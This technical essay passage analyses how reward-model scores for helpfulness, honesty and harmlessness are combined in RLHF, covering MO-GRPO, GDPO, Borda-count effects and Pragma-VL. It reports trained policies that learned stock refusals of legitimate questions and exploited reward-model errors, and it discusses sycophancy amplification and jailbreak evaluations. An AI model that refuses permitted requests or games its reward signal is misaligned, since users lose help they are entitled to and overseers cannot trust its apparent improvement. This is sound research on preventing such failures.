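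*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups are large and the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between score $j$ and the advantage is $\sigma_j/\sigma$, where $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of that score and of the total. If two equally weighted scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. The scores' correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first score hardly affects training.

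Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each score within the group before adding them. In a constructed example, helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | -0.48 |
| B | 7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 1.04 |
| C | 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | -0.56 |

The plain sum favours A, which is slightly more helpful than B and much more harmful. Normalising makes B the clear winner.

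Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. When they trained a small Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because the readability score rewarded such outputs. With MO-GRPO, 5.6% weren't in Chinese. Fixing the readability score by heavily penalizing output in the wrong language worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO. With this penalty, only 1.2% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, and an AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

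Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *GDPO* to normalise each score before adding them together. Suppose two responses can each earn 0 or 1 on two criteria. If one response earns 0 points in total and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of -0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns 2 points, so meeting both criteria is reinforced no more strongly than meeting one. Normalising each score separately doubles the advantages in the second case, to -1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums across the batch of prompts, which keeps the training signal the same size when developers add more criteria.

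Separate normalisation doesn't resolve conflicts, though. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every response. Liu and colleagues write that their method keeps the difference between these responses while GRPO loses it, but the difference remains only in the separate scores, not in their sum. Less extreme conflict weakens the signal without removing it. If two normalised scores have a correlation of $\rho$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with their sum. That is 0.71 for uncorrelated scores but only 0.42 for $\rho = -0.65$, about the rank correlation that Lee and colleagues measured between helpfulness and harmlessness.

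Normalising within a group also magnifies trivial differences. With two responses, harmlessness scores of 0.98 and 0.99 become -0.71 and 0.71, just as scores of 0.1 and 0.9 do. On a recipe prompt, a meaningless difference in harmlessness could cancel a large one in helpfulness. Using a fixed mean and standard deviation from an earlier dataset would avoid this. Ichihara and colleagues tried that too and got only slightly worse results, but they warn that the right values differ between kinds of text.

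Scaling the scores well doesn't make the weights reliable. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems correctly within a length limit, where staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. On one hard test, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Accuracy on the test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and changes to the weight then had steadier effects. A developer could likewise reward helpfulness only when harmlessness reaches a threshold, although these experiments didn't test that.

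Ichihara and colleagues note that giving the scores equal influence can also be a problem when one criterion, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style, or when one reward model is less reliable. A developer can still weight the normalised scores, but has to choose the weights.

### The six responses under each rule

The table applies several of these rules to the six responses about stopping a prescribed medicine. The last column gives the helpfulness score of each response whose harmlessness score is at least 0.6.

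| Response | Equal sum | Normalised sum | Minimum | Product | Harmlessness floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: plan for stopping within a week | **1.8** | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.126 | – |
| R2: instructions for stopping today | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.160 | – |
| R3: frank account of withdrawal | **1.8** | **0.87** | 0.3 | 0.162 | – |
| R4: general advice, phone the doctor first | **1.8** | 0.67 | **0.5** | **0.210** | **0.5** |
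| R5: ask a pharmacist | 1.6 | -0.19 | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.3 |
| R6: refusal with a false claim | 1.1 | -2.20 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, R1, R3 and R4 tie, so small changes in the weights determine which one ranks first. Putting 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on each of the others selects R1, which raters judged harmful. Moving the 40% to honesty selects R3, and moving it to harmlessness selects R4. Normalising the scores breaks the tie in favour of R3, because the honesty scores vary least and so gain the most influence.

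The minimum, the product and the floor all select R4, which raters ranked as the most helpful of the four harmless responses. The floor selects R4 at any level above 0.4 and up to 0.7. At 0.4, R2 also passes, and it is more helpful than R4 but harmful.

None of these rules can correct a wrong score. The harmlessness head mistakenly gave R3 a score of 0.3. If it had given 0.6, R3 would have won under every rule in the table.

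## What training on one number does to the separate criteria

The policy normally gets one number per response, whichever rule the developer uses to combine the scores. Training raises the average of that number, but some of the separate scores can fall. A conflict map predicts which ones will fall, at least at the start of training.

### From a conflict map to training pressure

The covariance rule for training on one criterion also works for a combined reward $R$. The best policy is again a reweighted reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that $t = 0$ means no training. For small $t$, $e^{tR}$ is close to $1 + tR$ and $Z$ is close to $1 + t\,\mathbb{E}[R]$. The average score on criterion $j$ is then

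$$\mathbb{E}_t[r_j] \approx \mathbb{E}[r_j] + t\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, R)$$

with the mean and the covariance on the right taken under the reference policy. If $R$ is a weighted sum of the scores, the covariance splits into one term per criterion:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, R) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

So a conflict map gives the initial training pressure on each criterion if its cells hold covariances instead of rank correlations. The pressure on a row's criterion is the sum of the row's cells, each multiplied by its column's weight. This is the map for the six responses about stopping a prescribed medicine, treated as equally likely. The diagonal cells are the variances of the scores.

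| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Weight of 1.6 on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.0756 | 0.0417 | -0.0633 | +0.054 | +0.016 |
| Honesty | 0.0417 | 0.0492 | -0.0442 | +0.047 | +0.020 |
| Harmlessness | -0.0633 | -0.0442 | 0.0692 | -0.038 | +0.003 |

When each score has a weight of 1, training lowers harmlessness even though it counts as much as the others. Helpfulness and honesty tend to rise together and both conflict with harmlessness, so their combined effect outweighs it. Adding a second head that duplicated the helpfulness score would make harmlessness fall more than twice as fast. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how many of the criteria rise together.

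Raising the weight on harmlessness to 1.6 makes all three scores rise, but only a narrow range of weights has this effect. Harmlessness falls if the weight is below about 1.55, and helpfulness falls if it is above about 1.85.

Some set of non-negative weights nearly always raises every score at first. If none did, some weighted sum of the scores would have to be identical for every response, because a variance can't be negative. So conflict between criteria doesn't by itself force any score to fall at the start of training, but it makes a fall likely if the developer chooses the weights without looking at the map.

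Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same link for any measurable behaviour in a response in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is positive if responses that show the behaviour have a higher average reward than responses that don't, and the behaviour then becomes more common at first. The raters judged R1 and R2 harmful. With equal weights, their average reward is 1.75, against 1.575 for the other four, so harmful responses become more common. With a weight of 1.6 on harmlessness, the average is 1.93 for R1 and R2 and 1.98 for the other four, so harmful responses become rarer.

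Shapira and colleagues applied this to agreement with users' false beliefs. They found that reward models often score agreeing with the user higher than correcting them, and that the difference between the two scores predicted whether training would increase agreement. The size of the change also depends on the reference policy. A policy that almost always corrects the user has little agreement for training to amplify.

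### How far the prediction holds

The covariance formula holds only near the reference policy. The exact averages for the six responses show what happens further away:

| $\beta$ | Equal weights: helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Weight of 1.6: helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
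| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the predicted direction is correct throughout. With the weight of 1.6, helpfulness rises slightly and then drops below its starting value, because the policy moves towards R4 and R5, which are safe but not very helpful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. At that point only the top-ranked responses matter, and the covariance over all six gives little information about them.

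Shapira and colleagues give an exact version for any $\beta$, which replaces $R$ in the covariance with $e^{R/\beta}$ and divides the result by $Z$. The exponential gives the highest rewards far more influence than the rest. Rare responses with very high rewards can therefore reverse the direction of a change, even if responses of their kind score poorly on average.

Some developers reset the reference policy to the current policy during training, which returns the penalty to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, training to the optimum $k$ times with resets gives the same policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would give the medicine policy in the row for $\beta = 0.1$, where helpfulness has already fallen. In the paper's experiments, resets and a smaller $\beta$ reached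 similar scores from the reward model, but resets gave a much higher true reward, so the theory doesn't fully describe real training.

A developer who uses the map should therefore recompute it on the current policy's responses as training goes on.

### One score learned from mixed comparisons

The combined rewards described so far are sums of separate scores with known weights. A reward model with a single head has no such weights. It learns from comparisons that different people made for different reasons, and training determines the trade-off between the criteria without anyone choosing it.

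Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what that trade-off is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison or which criterion they applied. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning a comparison against another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

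Suppose raters compare every pair of the six responses. Some judge only helpfulness and others only harmlessness, and they always choose the response that the matching head scores higher. R1 beats the other five responses on helpfulness and loses to all of them on harmlessness. If 73% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, roughly the share in HH-RLHF, R1's Borda count is 0.73.

| Response | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Borda count, 40% helpfulness | 60% helpfulness | 73% helpfulness |
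|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: plan for stopping within a week | 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.73** |
| R2: instructions for stopping today | 4 | 2 | 0.56 | **0.64** | 0.69 |
| R3: frank account of withdrawal | 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| R4: general advice, phone the doctor first | 2 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| R5: ask a pharmacist | 1 | 5 | **0.68** | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| R6: refusal with a false claim | 0 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

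The mix of training data determines how much weight each criterion gets. R5 scores highest when fewer than half of the comparisons are about helpfulness, R2 when between a half and two thirds are, and R1 when more than two thirds are. A team that collects more helpfulness data because it is cheaper therefore gives helpfulness more weight in its reward model, perhaps without meaning to. R4, which the raters judged the most helpful of the harmless responses, doesn't score highest with any mix.

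Borda count also ignores how much better one response is than another. If R1's advice were deadly and its harmlessness score were -5 instead of 0.2, its Borda count would still be 0.73, because it already loses every harmlessness comparison. A sum of the scores with the same 73% and 27% weights would move R1 from first place to last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it adds an average of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of comparisons favor the response that leaves it out.

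A single score isn't always this misleading. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Disagreement between criteria is not this kind of noise, because it raises R1 in one set of comparisons and lowers it in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone when the context is hidden. Recording which criterion each rater applied removes that source of hidden context, but differences between the raters remain.

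Researchers tested the effect on HH-RLHF by training one reward model on each half of the dataset and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
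| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a predicted distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the harmful responses being more helpful, which raises their combined score under Borda count. The theorem doesn't apply exactly here, because the two halves of HH-RLHF have different prompts, so a reward model can often use the prompt to identify which criterion the raters used. Jailbreak prompts are written to disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, which would make that cue unreliable.

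The last row comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. When they scored each response by the low end of its range, the model preferred far fewer harmful responses and lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. The model wasn't told which half of the data a comparison came from, but it learned from contradictions in the data that some responses divide opinion. The gain depended on the form of the distribution, and a version that assumed a normal distribution only reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 20.3%. They didn't compare either version with separate helpfulness and harmlessness heads, which they name as the obvious alternative when criterion labels exist.

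### Pragma-VL: one head against several

*Pragma-VL* makes a more direct comparison, using models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated responses from -2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose weights for the two according to how risky the question was. Three reward models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, learned from these labels:

- The single-head model predicts only the weighted score.
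- The sequential model first learns separate helpfulness and harmlessness heads. Its developers then freeze them and train a small network to turn the two scores into one.
- The parallel model learns the two criterion scores and the weighted score at the same time, with all three heads attached to the backbone.

A policy was then trained on the weighted score from each, and GPT-4o also judged the results. In the table, helpfulness and harmlessness are win rates against the untrained policy on the BeaverTails-V benchmark. The last two columns come from SIUO, a test in which a harmless image and a harmless question are dangerous in combination. "Effective" means the answer wasn't just a crude refusal.

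| Reward model | Weighted accuracy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Jailbreaks that succeed | SIUO, effective | SIUO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Single head | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 95.2% | 63.5% |

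The policy trained with the single head learned to give stock refusals to dangerous and legitimate questions alike. It did so even though GPT-4o was instructed to score an unexplained refusal -1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, well below a good answer or a well-explained refusal. The policy exploited the reward model's failure to learn GPT-4o's labels accurately.

It is tempting to conclude that a single score causes this kind of failure, but several other things differed:

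- **Training information.** The parallel model learned from the two criterion ratings as well as the weighted score. The single-head model saw only the weighted score. The extra labels could have improved the backbone whether or not anyone used the extra heads.
- **The prompt.** The sequential model also has separate heads, yet its policy barely improved. The network that combines its scores gets only the two scores, so it can't change the weights to suit the question, although the labels do.
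- **Examples of the failure.** The developers replaced 10% to 15% of the rejected responses in the comparison data with stock outputs that had fooled a single-head model. They report using identical data for all three designs. It isn't clear whether they retrained the single-head model after collecting its own failures.
- **Earlier training.** The figures for the parallel model are identical to those for the full Pragma-VL system, which also had extra training in recognising risky images. Without that training, the policy's win rates were 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness, still far above the other two designs. But 38.8% of jailbreaks then succeeded, slightly more than with the single head.

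The paper also includes a theorem that the parallel design always has the lowest error. The proof assumes that the model's parameters always affect a weighted sum and each of its parts in positively related ways. That isn't true of scores in general. In the medicine example, the equally weighted total has negative covariance with harmlessness.

All three policies were trained on one number, so Pragma-VL supports using separate labels to train the reward model. Zhang and colleagues' results with SMORM also support this. Neither result shows what happens to honesty, which has no head in Pragma-VL.

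### Is one number enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about a more general version of this question. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk.

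Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single number is too limited and that training powerful systems on one is dangerous. One of their objections is that some compromises on a Pareto front can never get the highest score. This applies to weighted sums, but not to other ways of combining scores into one number, such as taking their minimum or product.

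Vamplew and colleagues' other example, a lexicographic order, is harder to answer. Under this order, any gain in harmlessness outweighs any gain in helpfulness. No single number can represent the order when both scores vary continuously, but in practice scores have limited precision. If harmlessness comes in steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum with a weight of 11 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness ranks individual responses in this order. The sum departs from the order only when scores are averaged, because a large gain in average helpfulness can then outweigh a tiny increase in the chance of harm.

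Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replace the yes-or-no question with a list of conditions. They study preferences over what might happen, including gambles between outcomes. Maximising one number can represent such preferences if they satisfy four classical conditions:

1. **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
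3. **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Giving the agent a reward at each step that depends only on that step requires a fifth condition, about how the value of later events depends on earlier ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such rewards can't express some tasks. This limitation matters less for a reward model that scores a whole response after reading the whole conversation.

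Limits on average harm, like the one in Safe RLHF, violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 0.6. Always giving R4 (harmlessness 0.7) is better than always giving R2 (0.4), because R2 breaks the limit. Now suppose each policy gives R5 (0.9) half of the time. The R4 policy averages 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and the R2 policy averages 0.55 and 0.65. Both now satisfy the limit, so the R2 policy is better because it is more helpful. No fixed score for each response can produce both preferences. A lexicographic order violates continuity instead, because every gamble that includes some extra harm is worse than an option without it.

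Training on one number can still find the right policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy under a limit on a criterion's average score is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the scores without a limit, as long as some policy is strictly within the limit. Shapira and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sycophancy. Subtracting a particular penalty for agreement from the reward gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does.

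The right weight on harmlessness depends on the situation. Suppose the developer in the medicine example wants average harmlessness to stay at 0.55. The necessary weight is about 1.55 for the first small step, 1.44 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.24 at $\beta = 0.1$. It would change again with different responses or a different prompt. The developer can state the goal once using the separate scores, but has to keep recalculating the weight that achieves it. Safe RLHF's changing multiplier does this automatically.

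Defenders of a single number can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a chatbot has to give one answer, so something must rank the candidates. Separate heads still require that judgement, in the choice of weights, threshold or rule for combining the scores. In Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO, the user states the weights in the prompt, but training still uses a weighted sum and somebody still has to decide whether a criterion gets 80% or 20%.

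*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting the idea that some goals can't be compared. Someone may believe that no amount of helpfulness outweighs, equals or falls short of a given breach of honesty. A system can partly respect that view by handing the decision to a person, though it still has to rank handing over above answering. Vamplew and colleagues recommend handing over when the system is unsure which trade-off people want.

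Separate scores make the judgement easier to see and revise. A developer who decides that a policy is too willing to give dangerous advice can change the weights without new labels or a new reward model. The policy still needs more training, unless it takes its weights from the prompt. With a single head trained on mixed comparisons, the trade-off depends on the mix of data, and changing it means changing the data and retraining. Vamplew and colleagues add that people investigating a bad outcome can check which trade-off produced it and what a different one would have done. That benefit depends on each head measuring what its name suggests.

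### Do separate heads prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking is when a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. If the scores from separate heads are combined in a weighted sum, the policy can do this by exploiting just one head, because a large enough error there can outweigh accurate low scores from the others. This is a flaw in the argument that separate heads prevent reward hacking because the policy would have to exploit all of them at once.

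The covariance formula shows how much hacking to expect at first. Write the combined reward as $R = g + e$, where $g$ is what the developer wants and $e$ is the heads' total error, and suppose the two are unrelated. A small step then raises the average of $g$ in proportion to its variance and the average of $e$ in proportion to its own. The share of the apparent improvement that is really error is

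$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose two heads measure true qualities with a variance of 1 each, and each head adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. If the true qualities are uncorrelated, their sum has a variance of 2 and the summed error has a variance of 0.5, so 20% of the improvement in the summed score is error. If their correlation is -0.65, the variance of their sum falls to 0.7, because gains on one quality tend to come with losses on the other. The error variance stays at 0.5, so 42% of the improvement is error. Conflict between criteria therefore makes a summed reward easier to hack, even when each head is as accurate as before.

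Heads for different criteria measure different qualities, and heads on one backbone probably share mistakes. Averaging them therefore can't be relied on to reduce the error, as it could if they all measured the same quality and made independent mistakes.

The KL penalty limits the damage only if very large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states that the penalty "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification". Heavy-tailed errors have extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. When the heads' scores are added together, a single head with such errors is enough to cause the problem.

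Experiments show that separate scores alone are not sufficient. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, weak criterion scores made best-of-$n$ sampling worse, and Lee and colleagues' policies, trained with two separate reward models, still learned to refuse harmless questions. Joint training, as in SMORM and Pragma-VL, gave better results, as did combination rules that stop rewarding further increases in a score once it is high.

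Separate heads make some failures easier to notice. In the medicine example with equal weights, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the average total from 1.63 to 1.78 but lowers harmlessness from 0.55 to 0.42. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the policy had improved. However, if the policy has learned to exploit errors in the harmlessness head, that score will look fine too, and only an independent measure would reveal the problem.

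### Does one number teach a one-dimensional idea of good?

A single reward number doesn't show whether a response scored well for being helpful, honest or harmless. With equal weights, R1, R3 and R4 all total 1.8, although one is a harmful plan, one is a frank account and one is cautious advice. It doesn't follow that a model trained on this total comes to treat "good" as a single quality and can't distinguish being helpful from being honest or harmless, which is a more speculative claim.

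Research suggests that reward models trained on a single score often retain information about separate criteria. Luo and colleagues found separate directions for qualities such as humour in the features of reward models trained only on overall preferences. The MRMBench classifiers could also predict harmlessness well from the features of some public reward models, but not all. Much of this information may come from the original language model and have survived the reward training. These results are evidence against the claim that training on one score always erases the distinctions between criteria, but they don't show that it creates them.

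Vamplew and colleagues discuss a biological example that also counts against the claim. Natural selection in effect optimises one thing, reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. They accept that an artificial agent might develop several internal goals from one reward, but think it would have to modify its own structure to do so. They consider it more practical to design the goals in. Training a neural network already changes its internal features, so the obstacle may be smaller than they suggest. However, the analogy doesn't show which goals would emerge, or whether they would match the developer's criteria.

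MAESTRO provides the nearest evidence for policies. Its policy was trained on one number per response, but it answered differently when the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness changed, so it must have distinguished the two criteria to some degree. Varying the weights may have made this possible. Training with fixed weights does not create the same pressure to distinguish them.

A direct test would train two policies from the same language model until they reached the same average total score. One would train on a fixed sum of the scores, and the other would get a separate learning signal for each criterion. Researchers would then check whether the first policy was worse at recognising honest but unhelpful answers, or at changing its behaviour when told that one criterion now mattered more. No such experiment seems to exist. Comparing single-head and multi-head reward models can't replace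 it, because both kinds usually give the policy a single number.
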